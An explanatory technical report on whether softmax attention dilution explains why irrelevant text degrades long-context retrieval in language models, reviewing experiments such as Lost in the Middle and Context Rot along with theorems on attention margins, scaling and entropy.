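# Does attention dilution explain why irrelevant context distracts language models in long-context retrieval?

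## What goes wrong in long-context retrieval, and what could explain it?

In long-context retrieval, a language model has to find a particular piece of information in a long input and use it to answer a question. The input, called the context, is everything the model receives before it starts to answer, and may include search results, a contract or the history of a conversation. Models sometimes answer wrongly even when the right answer is in the context, and this happens more often when the context also contains a lot of irrelevant text.

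One common explanation is attention dilution. A language model uses attention to draw on earlier text, and attention divides a fixed total weight among everything in the context. Each added piece of text therefore leaves a smaller share for the piece that matters. Rival explanations attribute the problem to where the answer sits in the context, the kind of text the model was trained on, or mistakes the model makes after locating the answer.

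### How a transformer looks up a fact

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a simple retrieval test. The prompt contains five Wikipedia passages, with titles such as "List of Nobel laureates in Physics", "Norwegian Americans" and "Maria Goeppert Mayer", followed by a question asking who got the first Nobel Prize in physics. The target is the passage from the list of laureates, which contains the answer, Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen. The other four passages are distractors.

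Distractors differ in how closely they resemble the target. The passage on Goeppert Mayer, who won the physics prize decades later, is a similar distractor because it shares the topic but does not answer the question. A page of cooking instructions would be neutral filler. A passage naming someone else as the first laureate would be a conflicting statement.

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network built around attention. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). The vector then passes through a stack of layers that each add something to it, and the running total is called the token's residual stream. In the upper layers, the vector at "Röntgen" carries information about the surrounding sentence as well as the name, for example that this person won a prize in 1901.

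Attention moves information from one token to another. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head computes three vectors from each token's residual stream: a query, a key and a value. The query encodes what information would be useful at this token, the key encodes what kind of information the token holds, and the value is the content the head passes on.

The model answers the question by predicting what follows the last token of the prompt. An attention head at that token takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token in the context, which gives each token an attention score. In a well-trained model, some heads produce a query that matches the keys in the target better than the keys elsewhere, so the target's tokens get the highest scores.

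The softmax function then converts the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Each token's share is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. The attention mass of a stretch of text is the sum of its tokens' shares. The head multiplies every value by its share, adds up the results and writes the sum into the residual stream of the last token. If the target has an attention mass of 0.9, the sum consists mostly of the target's content, and later layers can turn it into the name Röntgen. With a mass of 0.1, nine tenths of the weight in the sum belongs to other text.

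Dot products alone don't depend on word order, so transformers also need a position encoding. The widely used rotary encoding rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, while ALiBi subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance between two tokens. With either method, the target's attention score depends partly on its position. Most language models also let a token attend only to tokens before it, so when the question comes last, the model has to process all the documents without any information about the question.

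### Early evidence of failure

The harm from irrelevant text first showed up in very short inputs. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school arithmetic problems. One problem asks for Jessica's age, given that Jessica is six years older than Claire and that Claire will be 20 in two years. The added sentence gives the age of Claire's father. OpenAI's Codex model, with a prompt that showed it how to reason step by step, solved 95.0% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. The team tried many different sentences on each problem, and Codex solved only 6 of the 100 problems correctly with every sentence.

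Selection may explain part of that fall. The team had chosen problems that at least one of its prompting methods could already solve, so almost any change to the wording was more likely to lower accuracy than to raise it. But selection does not explain why accuracy was 80.7% when the added sentence was off topic and 63.1% when it was on topic. Length cannot be the cause either, because the problems were only a few sentences long.

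The damage was also partly reversible. An instruction to ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, and a majority vote over 20 sampled answers raised it to 88.1%. For 99.7% of the problems, at least one of the 20 answers was right.

*Lost in the Middle* (July 2023) studied the question with longer inputs and an actual retrieval task. Liu and colleagues used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each paired with one Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. As distractors, they added the passages that a search system ranked as most relevant to the question among those without the answer. They varied the number of passages and where the one with the answer appeared. The contexts were short by current standards, at about 1,500 tokens for 10 passages and 4,400 for 30.

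The table below shows accuracy for the 16K version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. The middle column refers to the fifth of 10 passages, the tenth of 20 and the fifteenth of 30.

| Passages in the context | Target first | Target in the middle | Target last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.9% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| 20 | 75.7% | 54.1% | 63.1% |
| 30 | 73.4% | 50.9% | 63.7% |

The same model scored 88.6% when the target was the only passage, and 56.0% from memory with no passages. It therefore did worse with 20 or 30 passages and the target in the middle than with no context, even though the passages included the answer.

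The table also shows that the effect of length depended on position. Going from 10 passages to 30 lowered accuracy by about 10 points in the middle and 3.5 points at the start, but did not lower it at the end. GPT-3.5-Turbo was an extreme case, though. For Anthropic's Claude-1.3, the best and worst of the five positions tested with 20 passages were only about four points apart.

Two further experiments by Liu and colleagues help narrow down the cause. In the first, they replaced the search results with random Wikipedia passages. Every model did better, but accuracy still depended on the target's position. The second replaced natural language with a list of random keys, each paired with a random value, and the model had to return the value for one key. With 300 pairs, GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K) fell to 45.6% accuracy at its worst position, while Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect.

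When the requested key appeared before the list as well as after it, GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K) reached 100% accuracy at the same length. The list was no shorter or easier to search, so a good part of that failure came from processing the pairs before the key was given. The same change barely affected results on the Wikipedia questions.

By 2025 several models accepted a million tokens or more, and the best ones had near-perfect scores on the "needle in a haystack" test, which hides one sentence in a long unrelated text. That July, Hong, Troynikov and Huber argued in *Context Rot* that this test was too easy. They work at Chroma, which sells retrieval software and so has a commercial interest in short, well-chosen contexts. They tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, at eight context lengths with the target in eleven positions.

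One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate, and the target sentence in the context contained the answer, which was to write every week. Accuracy fell as the context grew, and it fell faster when the target was less similar in meaning to the question. Adding one similar distractor, such as a sentence about advice from a college professor, lowered accuracy further. Adding four lowered it more, and the harm grew with context length. When they failed, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models often gave a confident wrong one.

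Unlike the 2023 experiments, the Chroma tests showed no notable effect of position. They used newer models and a different task, and either could explain the difference.

Hong and colleagues kept the question and target fixed, added only irrelevant text, and concluded that input length itself was the main factor. That conclusion is too strong for the design, because the added text came from essays or research papers, and the team had deliberately written targets that matched a common topic of the collection. A longer context therefore also contained more text on the target's topic. In the essays, models found targets about information retrieval more easily than targets about writing, though the same comparison in the research papers showed hardly any difference. Yinuo Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, notes that the Chroma study had no condition with visible neutral filler,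 which is needed to separate length from content.

### How current models perform

The scores from 2023 and 2025 no longer describe the best models. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, with a context window of about one million tokens. Küstür (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra güvenlik testinde yüzde 100 yaptı, OpenAI yeni bir eşiği aştı*, reports the model's results on MRCR v2, a test of retrieving one particular instance of a request from a long conversation with several similar ones. The version with eight such instances is a demanding test of how well a model handles similar distractors.

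| Context length | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 91.5% | 100% |
| 512,000 to 1 million tokens | 73.8% | 96.3% |

Accuracy still declined with length, but in GPT-6 Astra the decline began at lengths more than a hundred times those in *Lost in the Middle*.

Tasks that require more than retrieval remain harder. GraphWalks fills the context with a network of nodes and links. In one version, the model must trace the network outward from a starting node, step by step. In another, it only has to list the nodes that link directly to a given one. According to Agentpedia, which draws on Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos 5 had an F1 score of 91.1 on the tracing task at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at one million. F1 combines the share of correct nodes the model found with the share of its reported nodes that were correct. The network grows with the context,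 so the longer version also demands more work. On the listing task, the same model scored 97.5 at one million tokens, so it could evidently still find links in a long context but did worse when it had to chain many of them together.

Both companies have since released newer models (OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so these figures may understate what models can now do.

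A perfect score at several hundred thousand tokens shows that language models do not inevitably fail at retrieval in contexts of that size, but it does not explain why earlier models failed. Better training, a modified attention mechanism or more reasoning before the answer could each have produced the improvement. Outside researchers cannot inspect attention inside these closed models, and most of the evidence on mechanisms comes from much smaller open ones.

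### Four candidate explanations

An experimenter can lengthen the context with neutral filler, replace the filler with distractors similar to the target, or move the target within the context. The candidate explanations predict different results for each change.

If **attention dilution** is the cause, the query still matches the target as well as before, but the other tokens together take up more of the total attention. Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind gave this explanation in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information leads to worse results*. He advised trimming irrelevant content because a model has to divide its attention over the entire input.

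If dilution is the cause, neutral filler should lower accuracy gradually, by an amount that depends on the margin, the gap between the target's attention score and a distractor's. Similar distractors should do more damage per token than neutral filler, because their keys also match the query and so receive higher scores. Moving the target should not change accuracy, since the last token attends to the same set of tokens regardless of their order. Dilution could explain the results of Shi and colleagues only if the single irrelevant sentence received high attention scores, because one sentence adds too few tokens to dilute attention by number alone.

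**Position bias** means that the target's place affects how well the model can use it, even with length and content held fixed. If this explains the failures, accuracy should change when the target moves, but not when one kind of distractor replaces another. Extra filler should hurt mainly when it pushes the target into a bad position. The table for GPT-3.5-Turbo largely fits this pattern, with heavy losses when the target is in the middle and none when it is at the end. *Found in the Middle* (2024) provides some direct support. It tested a replacement position encoding on questions with ten documents and on lists of 50 key-value pairs, and the replacement narrowed the accuracy gap between positions modestly, by about 2 to 4 percentage points.

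A model's **training data** may have included few long contexts, few targets in the middle, or few distractors that resemble the target. Accuracy should then drop under any of these conditions that were rare in training, but not under those that were common. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Flan-UL2, which was trained on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. Within that length, accuracy differed by only 1.9 points between the best and worst target positions. On longer inputs, accuracy was lower when the target was in the middle.

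If this explanation is right, more suitable training should also reduce the failures without any change to the architecture. In *Never Lost in the Middle*, He, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a model on question-answering tasks designed to make the target's position irrelevant. The model beat the best earlier models by 13.7 percentage points when the documents were shuffled. This gain shows that training can help, but not what the training changed inside the model.

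Even when the attention heads deliver the right information, later steps may go wrong. The model might answer from memory, follow a conflicting statement, or make a reasoning error. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts two months, and the question is how much a year's supply costs. After they added a sentence about a neighbor's shampoo, the model restated the price and the two months correctly but then multiplied $8 by 12 instead of by 6.

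In its pure form, this explanation predicts that accuracy falls while the attention mass on the target holds steady. Neutral filler and changes in position should have little effect, but distractors should lower accuracy when they offer a plausible wrong answer or complicate the reasoning.

| Explanation | Add neutral filler | Swap filler for similar distractors | Move the target | Inside the model when accuracy falls |
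|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention dilution | Gradual loss, smaller if the margin is large | Larger loss at the same length | No change | Target keeps its attention score but loses attention mass |
| Position bias | Loss only if the target ends up in a bad position | No change | Loss in some positions | In many cases, a lower attention score for the target in those positions |
| Training data | Loss beyond the lengths common in training | Loss if such distractors were rare in training | Loss where training rarely placed answers | Scores or later processing go wrong under unfamiliar conditions |
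| Failure after the target is found | Little change | Loss if distractors suggest another answer or complicate the reasoning | Little change | Target keeps its attention mass |

Changing the length of a context also changes the target's position. A target at the midpoint of a 1,000-token context is 500 tokens away from a question at the end, while at the midpoint of a 30,000-token context it is 15,000 tokens away. An experimenter can hold constant either the target's relative depth or its distance from the question, but not both. A drop in accuracy under neutral filler may therefore be an effect of position rather than length, and researchers can't distinguish the two from accuracy alone.

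More than one of these explanations can hold at the same time. Training sets the weights that produce queries and keys, and therefore the attention scores that the softmax normalizes. A model that has learned to score targets far above filler can tolerate much more filler than one that scores them only slightly higher. Position encoding also affects these scores. If the target receives little attention mass, the cause may be the number of other tokens, a drop in the target's own score because of its position, or the model's failure to learn to match this kind of question with this kind of passage. Only comparing the scores before the softmax can distinguish these cases.

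## How does the softmax dilute attention, and when must it do so?

Irrelevant text always takes some attention from the target, but the amount ranges from negligible to overwhelming, depending on the margin and the number of distractors.

### The target's attention mass

Suppose the target is a single token. Dividing the numerator and denominator of its softmax share by the exponential of its own score leaves an expression that contains only the margins:

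mass = 1 / (1 + sum of e^(−margin) over all distractors)

Every distractor, however irrelevant, adds a positive amount to the sum and so lowers the target's mass. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with sparse attention, which can give weak tokens a weight of exactly zero. But the amount a distractor adds can be tiny. A token that scores 10 points below the target adds e^(−10), or about 0.000045. The table shows the target's mass when all distractors have the same margin.

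| Distractor tokens | Margin 5 | Margin 10 | Margin 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.9997 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.997 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.18 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.77 |

The target loses half its attention weight when the number of distractors reaches e^margin, which is about 150 at a margin of 5, 22,000 at 10 and 3.3 million at 15. A tenfold increase in distractors has the same effect as lowering the margin by 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10.

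A few strong distractors can dilute attention as much as thousands of weak ones. Ten tokens from near-copies of the target, each at margin 1, reduce the target's mass to 0.21. About 81,000 tokens at margin 10 would have the same effect. With both the ten strong tokens and 10,000 weak ones at margin 10 in the context, the target's mass is 0.19. Deleting the weak tokens would raise it only to 0.21, while deleting the strong ones would raise it to 0.69.

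*The First Drop of Ink* (2026), which also measured margins, derives a version of the formula with one margin for weak distractors and another for hard ones. It proves that increasing the proportion of hard distractors always lowers the target's mass. Each additional hard distractor lowers it by less than the one before. In the example with 10,000 weak tokens, the first strong token lowers the target's mass from 0.69 to 0.55, and the tenth from 0.21 to 0.19.

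### When attention has to disperse

In the table, a large enough margin protects the target from dilution at any given length, but Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that no fixed margin does so at every length.

Their argument starts from a head whose scores stay between two fixed limits at any context length. They call the distance between the highest and lowest score the spread. A token's weight is largest when its own score is at the upper limit and all others are at the lower one. Even then, the softmax denominator has n terms, one for each token, and each is at least the exponential of the lower limit, so the weight cannot exceed e^spread / n. With a fixed spread, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so every token's weight approaches zero as the context grows.

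They then show that scores in a transformer stay between fixed limits. A model has a finite vocabulary, so only finitely many vectors can enter the first layer. The feedforward layers are continuous functions, so they map one bounded region to another. Attention layers output weighted averages, which stay within the bounds of the values. After any number of layers, the queries and keys therefore still lie in a region whose size does not depend on context length, and their dot products are bounded in the same way. For any trained model of this kind, there is a context length beyond which no token gets more than 1% of a head's attention, and a greater length beyond which none gets more than 0.1%.

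This result also holds for rotary position encoding, because rotating a vector leaves its length unchanged. It does not hold for ALiBi, whose penalty grows without limit as tokens get further away. The exponentials of those penalties add up to a finite total even in an endless context, so an ALiBi head can keep its attention on nearby tokens. But the same penalty suppresses attention to distant tokens, so ALiBi does not help when the target is far away.

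The team also trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of at most 16 items. On sets of that size, the head put nearly all its attention on the right item. As the team repeatedly doubled the set size, the attention became closer to uniform.

How much the theorem matters for language models depends on how long a context must be before attention has to spread out. Veličković and colleagues ran a code file of about 4,000 tokens through two of Google's Gemma models and measured how widely each head spread its attention.

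| Model | Average spread | Widest spread | Length at which the bound starts to limit the average spread | Length at which it starts to limit the widest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 5.69 | 14.78 | About 300 tokens | About 2.6 million tokens |
| Gemma 7B | 5.82 | 32.74 | About 340 tokens | More than 100 trillion tokens |

The last two columns follow from the formula, since the bound drops below 1 only when n exceeds e^spread. In a head with Gemma 2B's average spread, no single token can hold more than about 7% of the attention at 4,000 tokens. For the heads with the widest spread, the theorem has no practical consequence at any context length current models accept. Retrieval may depend on a few unusually sharp heads, in which case the average spread is the wrong measure. The code file also contained no question, so heads that look up answers may have had little to match and could show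 a wider spread on a retrieval task.

*Causal Optimal-Transport Attention* (2026) proves a similar result for scores between −B and B, but notes that the bound is informative only when the context is much longer than e^(2B).

How widely a model spreads its attention also depends on its training. Veličković and colleagues show that sharp attention requires large weights in the matrices that produce queries and keys. Training only on short contexts does little to make these weights large enough for long ones, so training on longer contexts could delay dispersion to greater lengths without eliminating it.

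### How large the margin has to be

We can also fix the context length instead of the scores and work out what margin the target needs. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this in two lemmas.

By their lemma on score dilution, if at least m distractors score within Δ points of the target, the target's mass cannot exceed 1 / (1 + m·e^(−Δ)). This bound is the formula for the target's mass with all other distractors left out. If a constant fraction of the context scores within a constant distance of the target, the mass must therefore approach zero as the context grows. For example, if 1% of tokens score within 3 points, the target can hold at most 0.17 of the mass in a context of 10,000 tokens and 0.002 in a context of a million.

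The other lemma gives a sufficient margin. The target holds a mass of at least 0.9 if it scores 9.1 points above every distractor in a context of 1,000 tokens, or 16.0 points above in a context of a million. This margin grows with the logarithm of the context length. It must grow at this rate only in the worst case, when all distractors score close together just below the target, though Bansal and colleagues state the conclusion without this restriction. For example, if one distractor is 3 points below the target and a million others are 20 points below, the target still holds a mass of 0.95.

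They tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on finding a one-line bug in increasing amounts of code and on finding the single faulty entry in a bank log of 25 to 500 operations. Accuracy fell sharply as the input grew. Letting the model reason before answering helped with short inputs, but the benefit nearly disappeared with long ones. They argue that the benefit shrinks because each reasoning token reads the context through the same attention mechanism and can pick up the target's content only in proportion to its own attention mass on the target. They propose briefly retraining the model's query matrices on each new input.

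The bank log may not be a good test of that explanation, because a longer log gives the model more operations to check as well as more distractors. The model has to check every operation to find the faulty entry, which might contain an arithmetic error or a duplicate payment.

If the required margin grows with the logarithm of the length, an obvious remedy is to multiply all attention scores by that logarithm. Chiang and Cholak proposed this length-aware scaling in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022). They built on Michael Hahn's proof, in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019), that a single input symbol has little influence on a transformer's output when the input is long.

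Chiang and Cholak studied a simple retrieval task, in which a transformer must decide whether a string of zeros and ones starts with a one. In one of their constructions, a head gives the first bit a score of c and every other token a score of 0. The softmax then gives the first bit e^c times the weight of any other token, and the answer is the bit value with the most total weight. With c = 5, the first bit has about 148 times the weight of any other token, so the answer is right for every string of up to 148 bits. In longer strings, the other bits can outweigh the first if enough of them differ from it.

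Trained transformers behaved similarly. A model trained on strings of length 10 did hardly better than guessing on strings of length 1,000. The shorter the training strings, the less attention the first bit received at length 1,000.

The team then multiplied all scores by log n, where n is the number of tokens. With c = 1, this gives the first bit a weight of n before normalization, which always exceeds the combined weight of the rest. Models trained with this change reached perfect accuracy on strings of length 1,000, whatever length they had trained on. In English-to-Vietnamese translation, scaling raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 11.4 to 12.4 when the model was trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones. When training and test sentences covered the same range of lengths, scaling made no significant difference.

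Multiplying the logits by log n changes what a distractor at margin m adds to the sum from e^(−m) to n^(−m). Together, n such distractors add n^(1−m), which shrinks as the context grows if m is above 1 and increases if m is below 1. Scaling therefore helps when the target is already clearly ahead, but not when it is nearly tied with a large part of the context. Some later designs, such as Scalable-Softmax, build a similar factor into the model.

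Theorists disagree about how strongly attention should sharpen as context length n grows. In a simplified model, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, find that the critical factor is log n. With a much smaller factor, all tokens collapse towards the same direction, and with a much larger one, each token attends only to itself. Other analyses arrive at the square root of log n, or at the square of log n. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, attribute the difference to how many competing scores lie close to the highest one. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) also attributes it to the distribution of competing scores. Contexts of the same length can therefore require different margins.

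### Outranked or outweighed

A head can fail to retrieve the target even when the target has the highest score, because many lower-scoring tokens together receive more attention weight. This is a mass failure, as opposed to a ranking failure, in which a distractor scores higher than the target and the head mostly copies the wrong text.

Sharpening attention helps when many low-scoring distractors dilute the target's weight, but hurts when a distractor outscores the target. A target that scores 10 points above each of 100,000 distractors gets 0.18 of the attention, and doubling all the scores raises this to 0.9998. But if the only distractor scores 1 point higher than the target, doubling the scores lowers the target's share from 0.27 to 0.12.

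The two failures also set in at different rates as the context grows. Suppose the N distractor scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The highest is roughly σ√(2 log N), so the target has to score above that to rank first. To hold half the attention mass, the target's exponential has to equal the sum of the distractors' exponentials, which takes a score of about log N + σ²/2 when σ is small. The table gives both thresholds for σ = 1.

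| Distractor tokens | Target score needed to rank first | Target score needed for half the mass |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 14.3 |

A target with a score of 8 would almost certainly rank first among either a thousand or a million distractors, but it would receive 64% of the attention among a thousand and only 0.2% among a million.

In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) turn the ranking condition into a theorem about accuracy. They assume that a model does no better than a base rate, such as chance, whenever the target's mass falls below some threshold. A single distractor that scores far enough above the target can push the mass below that threshold. If each distractor has a fixed chance of doing so, the probability that none does shrinks towards zero as the number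 of distractors grows. The model can keep its accuracy only if the target's score grows at least as fast as σ√(2 log N).

The proof uses only the highest-scoring distractor and ignores the rest of the denominator, so the condition is necessary but not sufficient. According to the paper, cumulative growth of the denominator can also cause failure.

Park (2026), in *Beyond Multiplicity Correction*, works out which of the two matters more. When the standard deviation σ is below √(2 log N), the distractors' mass comes from very many ordinary tokens, and mass failure begins well before ranking failure. Above that threshold, a few extreme scores dominate, and both failures begin at about the same point. For 4,000 tokens, the threshold is about 4.1. If scores in Gemma followed a normal distribution, the average spread in the code file would correspond to a σ of roughly 0.7, and the widest spread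 in Gemma 7B to about 4. The many weak tokens would then be the greater problem in a typical head, while the sharpest head would be close to the threshold.

Park also separates two effects of repetitive text. Adding another copy of a distractor always increases the denominator. But if the number of tokens stays the same and their scores become more alike, the expected logarithm of the distractors' total weight falls, because fewer of them reach extreme values independently. Repeated passages are therefore harmful because they add tokens, and their similarity slightly reduces the harm.

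In a small trained network, one can tell the failures apart by keeping the same scores and setting the softmax temperature to zero, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring candidate. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, did this with networks trained on the card game SET to judge whether two cards on the table form a valid set with a card in hand. The networks had trained with 8 cards on the table, and their accuracy fell to 72.0% with 364. At zero temperature, the same trained networks reached 99.8% with 364 cards. They had learned to rank the right pair first, but the softmax had given too much weight to the thousands of other pairs.

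The result was different for the task of finding the largest item in a set, which Veličković and colleagues also used to illustrate dispersion. With 4,096 items, Mohsenvand's softmax networks were right only 36.3% of the time, even at zero temperature. Their scores were off by a few thousandths of the full range, which did not matter among the 16 items of a training set, but among thousands of items the largest two often differ by less than that. The networks in Mohsenvand's replication did worse than the published ones, so the exact figure may not carry over. Still, dispersed attention in a failing network does not prove that dispersion caused the failure. Veličković and colleagues similarly warn against switching a trained model to zero temperature, since the wrong item sometimes has the highest score.

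Both problems appear together in language models. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, kept one supporting fact fixed and added up to about 4,000 tokens of background text. In four open models, the fact's tokens moved down the attention ranking and lost attention mass, and the models assigned less probability to the right answer. As the context grew, an individual background token became less likely to outrank the fact, but the number ahead of the fact still rose because there were so many more background tokens. For example, if the chance falls from 1% to 0.5% while the background grows from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, the number ahead of the fact doubles from 10 to 20.

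### Why a small mass need not mean a wrong answer

The theorems are about attention mass, and they don't show that diluted attention leads to wrong answers. Bansal and colleagues build that link into their definition of retrieval, which succeeds only if the target's mass exceeds a threshold. Ghaffari and colleagues assume the link. Neither the definition nor the assumption can be relied on for a real model.

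One reason is that a trained model may have a wide enough margin for the context length. Ghaffari and colleagues hid a secret code among generic sentences and asked Gemma 3 4B to find it. Accuracy was 100% with 20 distractor sentences and with 400, or about 5,400 tokens. The statistical assumptions behind their theorem held only loosely. The logarithms of the sentences' attention were not normally distributed, and at 100 sentences they were not independent. In Llama 3 8B, the highest values still grew roughly as predicted, staying within 7% of √(2 log N) at all three lengths tested. In Gemma, one of the three was about 50% above the prediction.

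Accuracy did fall sharply when the team replaced the filler with copies of the target sentence that gave a different code. It was 67% when one of the 50 distractors was such a copy, 33% with two, and 7% with 20. But nothing in the wording marked which code was right, so even a reader who understood every sentence could only guess, and would be right 50%, 33% and 5% of the time. With 15 trials per condition, the results do not differ clearly from guessing, so they are not strong evidence for the theorem.

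The effect of the distractors' attention mass also depends on their values, which may be close to zero or cancel each other out. Chiang and Cholak demonstrate this with a second construction for recognizing strings that start with a one, in which every token except the first bit has a value of exactly zero. The first bit's mass still shrinks as the string grows, but the other tokens add nothing to the output, so the answer is right at every length. The model does become less confident. With a score of c = 5 and 1,000 tokens, the probability of the right answer is about 52%. Layer normalization, which rescales vectors to a standard size, can restore much of that confidence.

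Even when the other values are not zero, they do less harm if they partly cancel. In the construction where each bit votes, a head with c = 5 fails on the worst string at 149 bits. But in a random string, zeros and ones roughly balance, so the formula implies that the head would still be right about 84% of the time at 22,000 bits, even though the first bit has less than 1% of the attention mass.

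Mudarisov and colleagues found a sign of something similar in language models. They kept only the highest-ranked tokens in every head and measured how many the model needed to perform nearly as well as before. When they rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1, the model often needed substantially fewer tokens. The discarded tokens had therefore contributed partly to the overall size of the head's output, which rescaling could restore.

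Distractors therefore do the most harm when their value vectors push the output towards a particular wrong answer. A passage that names another laureate could do this, while a thousand tokens of cooking instructions might mostly add noise, even if both receive the same attention mass.

### Why dilution alone cannot produce a U-shaped curve

If scores depend only on content, the target's position does not change the sum in the formula. Dilution alone therefore predicts the same accuracy at every position, whereas *Lost in the Middle* reports a U-shaped curve, with higher accuracy when the target is near the start or end of the context.

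Tokens can usually attend only to earlier text, however, so those near the start build their representations from fewer tokens. Dilution in the lower layers could therefore favor targets that come early. But this advantage would decline steadily with position, so it could not explain why accuracy recovers for targets near the end.

A U-shape requires scores that depend on position. Vasylenko and colleagues write an attention score as the dot product of query and key plus a separate term for position. With ALiBi, that term favors recent tokens, which could raise the end of the curve but not the beginning. Ghaffari and colleagues averaged attention by sentence position, regardless of content, and found a U-shape in Gemma 3 4B at 20 and 50 sentences. At 100 sentences they found a sharp step instead, possibly because some of the model's layers attend only to nearby text.

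Dilution can still make an existing position bias worse. Suppose the target has a margin of 10 at the end of the context but only 8 in the middle. With 100 distractors, this difference would hardly matter, since the target's mass is 0.995 at the end and 0.97 in the middle. With 10,000 distractors, the same 2-point penalty lowers its mass from 0.69 to 0.23. Dilution combined with position bias would fit the results for GPT-3.5-Turbo, where extra passages hurt performance most when the target was in the middle.

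## What does the entropy of attention tell us?

Researchers testing the dilution explanation on a trained model commonly measure how spread out its attention is with attention entropy, which turns a head's attention shares at one token into a single number. They can compute it without knowing where the answer is, so it cannot show whether the attention is in the right place.

### Entropy grows with length by itself

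If a head gives token i a share p_i of its attention, its entropy is

H = −sum of p_i · log p_i over all tokens

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. In a context of four tokens, a head that gives 0.97 to one token and 0.01 to each of the others has an entropy of 0.17 nats. A head that gives 0.25 to each token has an entropy of 1.39 nats, or log 4, the highest value possible with four tokens. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of tokens, which is 1.2 for the first head and 4 for the second.

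The maximum entropy for n tokens is log n, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 tokens and 13.8 for a million. Entropy can therefore rise with length even if the target loses no attention. Suppose a head always gives half its attention to a one-token target and spreads the other half evenly over the distractor tokens. Its entropy is 4.1 nats with 1,000 distractor tokens and 7.6 with a million, but the target's attention mass stays at 0.5. If a head's scores stay within a fixed range, as in the theorem of Veličković and colleagues, its entropy is at most the width of that range below log n, so it must eventually grow as the context gets longer.

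Some researchers correct for length by dividing the entropy by log n, which gives a value from 0 to 1 at any length. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this normalized entropy to study how models learn to reason. But the correction is imperfect. For the head that always gives the target half its attention, normalized entropy falls from 0.60 to 0.55 as the number of distractors grows from 1,000 to a million, as if the attention had become slightly sharper.

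### Cutting the context into pieces

*Attention Entropy is a Key Factor* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a very strong correlation between entropy and poor performance when the context of Llama-3.1-8B was split into pieces. Tokens in a piece could attend only to earlier tokens in the same piece, and each piece had its own position numbering. Only the question at the end could attend to all the pieces. This parallel encoding saves computation, but the model had never encountered it in training. The table shows accuracy with about 8,000 tokens of text.

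| Pieces | Questions about retrieved documents | Synthetic recall tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal reading) | 60.3% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 48.8% | 41.0% |
| 16 | 41.8% | 2.2% |
| 64 | 33.0% | 0.0% |

Parallel encoding also raised the entropy of attention from the question's tokens. In a separate task, where the model predicted the last 1,000 tokens of a text, entropy had a correlation of about 0.95 with perplexity, a measure of prediction error.

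Zhang and colleagues suggested that high attention entropy usually reflects uncertainty and confusion. Li and colleagues later found little sign of this link in a different setting. Across 97,995 tokens of model responses, attention entropy correlated at only −0.19 with the model's uncertainty about the next token.

Text length cannot explain the higher entropy in the parallel-encoding study, because the amount of text was the same however finely the team cut it. The team traced the change to the attention scores. Key vectors normally get longer as a text goes on, but in separately encoded pieces they stayed shorter, especially at the start of each piece. Shorter keys produced scores closer to zero, which made attention more even. Since unfamiliar input changed the scores and no extra tokens enlarged the softmax denominator, the result fits the training-data explanation better than dilution.

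The team also noted that correlation does not imply causation, and tried lowering the entropy in two ways. The first used a shared prefix that every piece could attend to, in place of the separate attention sinks at the start of each piece, which are tokens that receive much attention but contribute little content. The second kept only the two pieces with the strongest attention. Both methods lowered entropy and improved performance, especially when there were many pieces. With 64 pieces, selection raised accuracy from 33.0% to 48.5% on the document questions and from 0% to 24.9% on the recall tasks.

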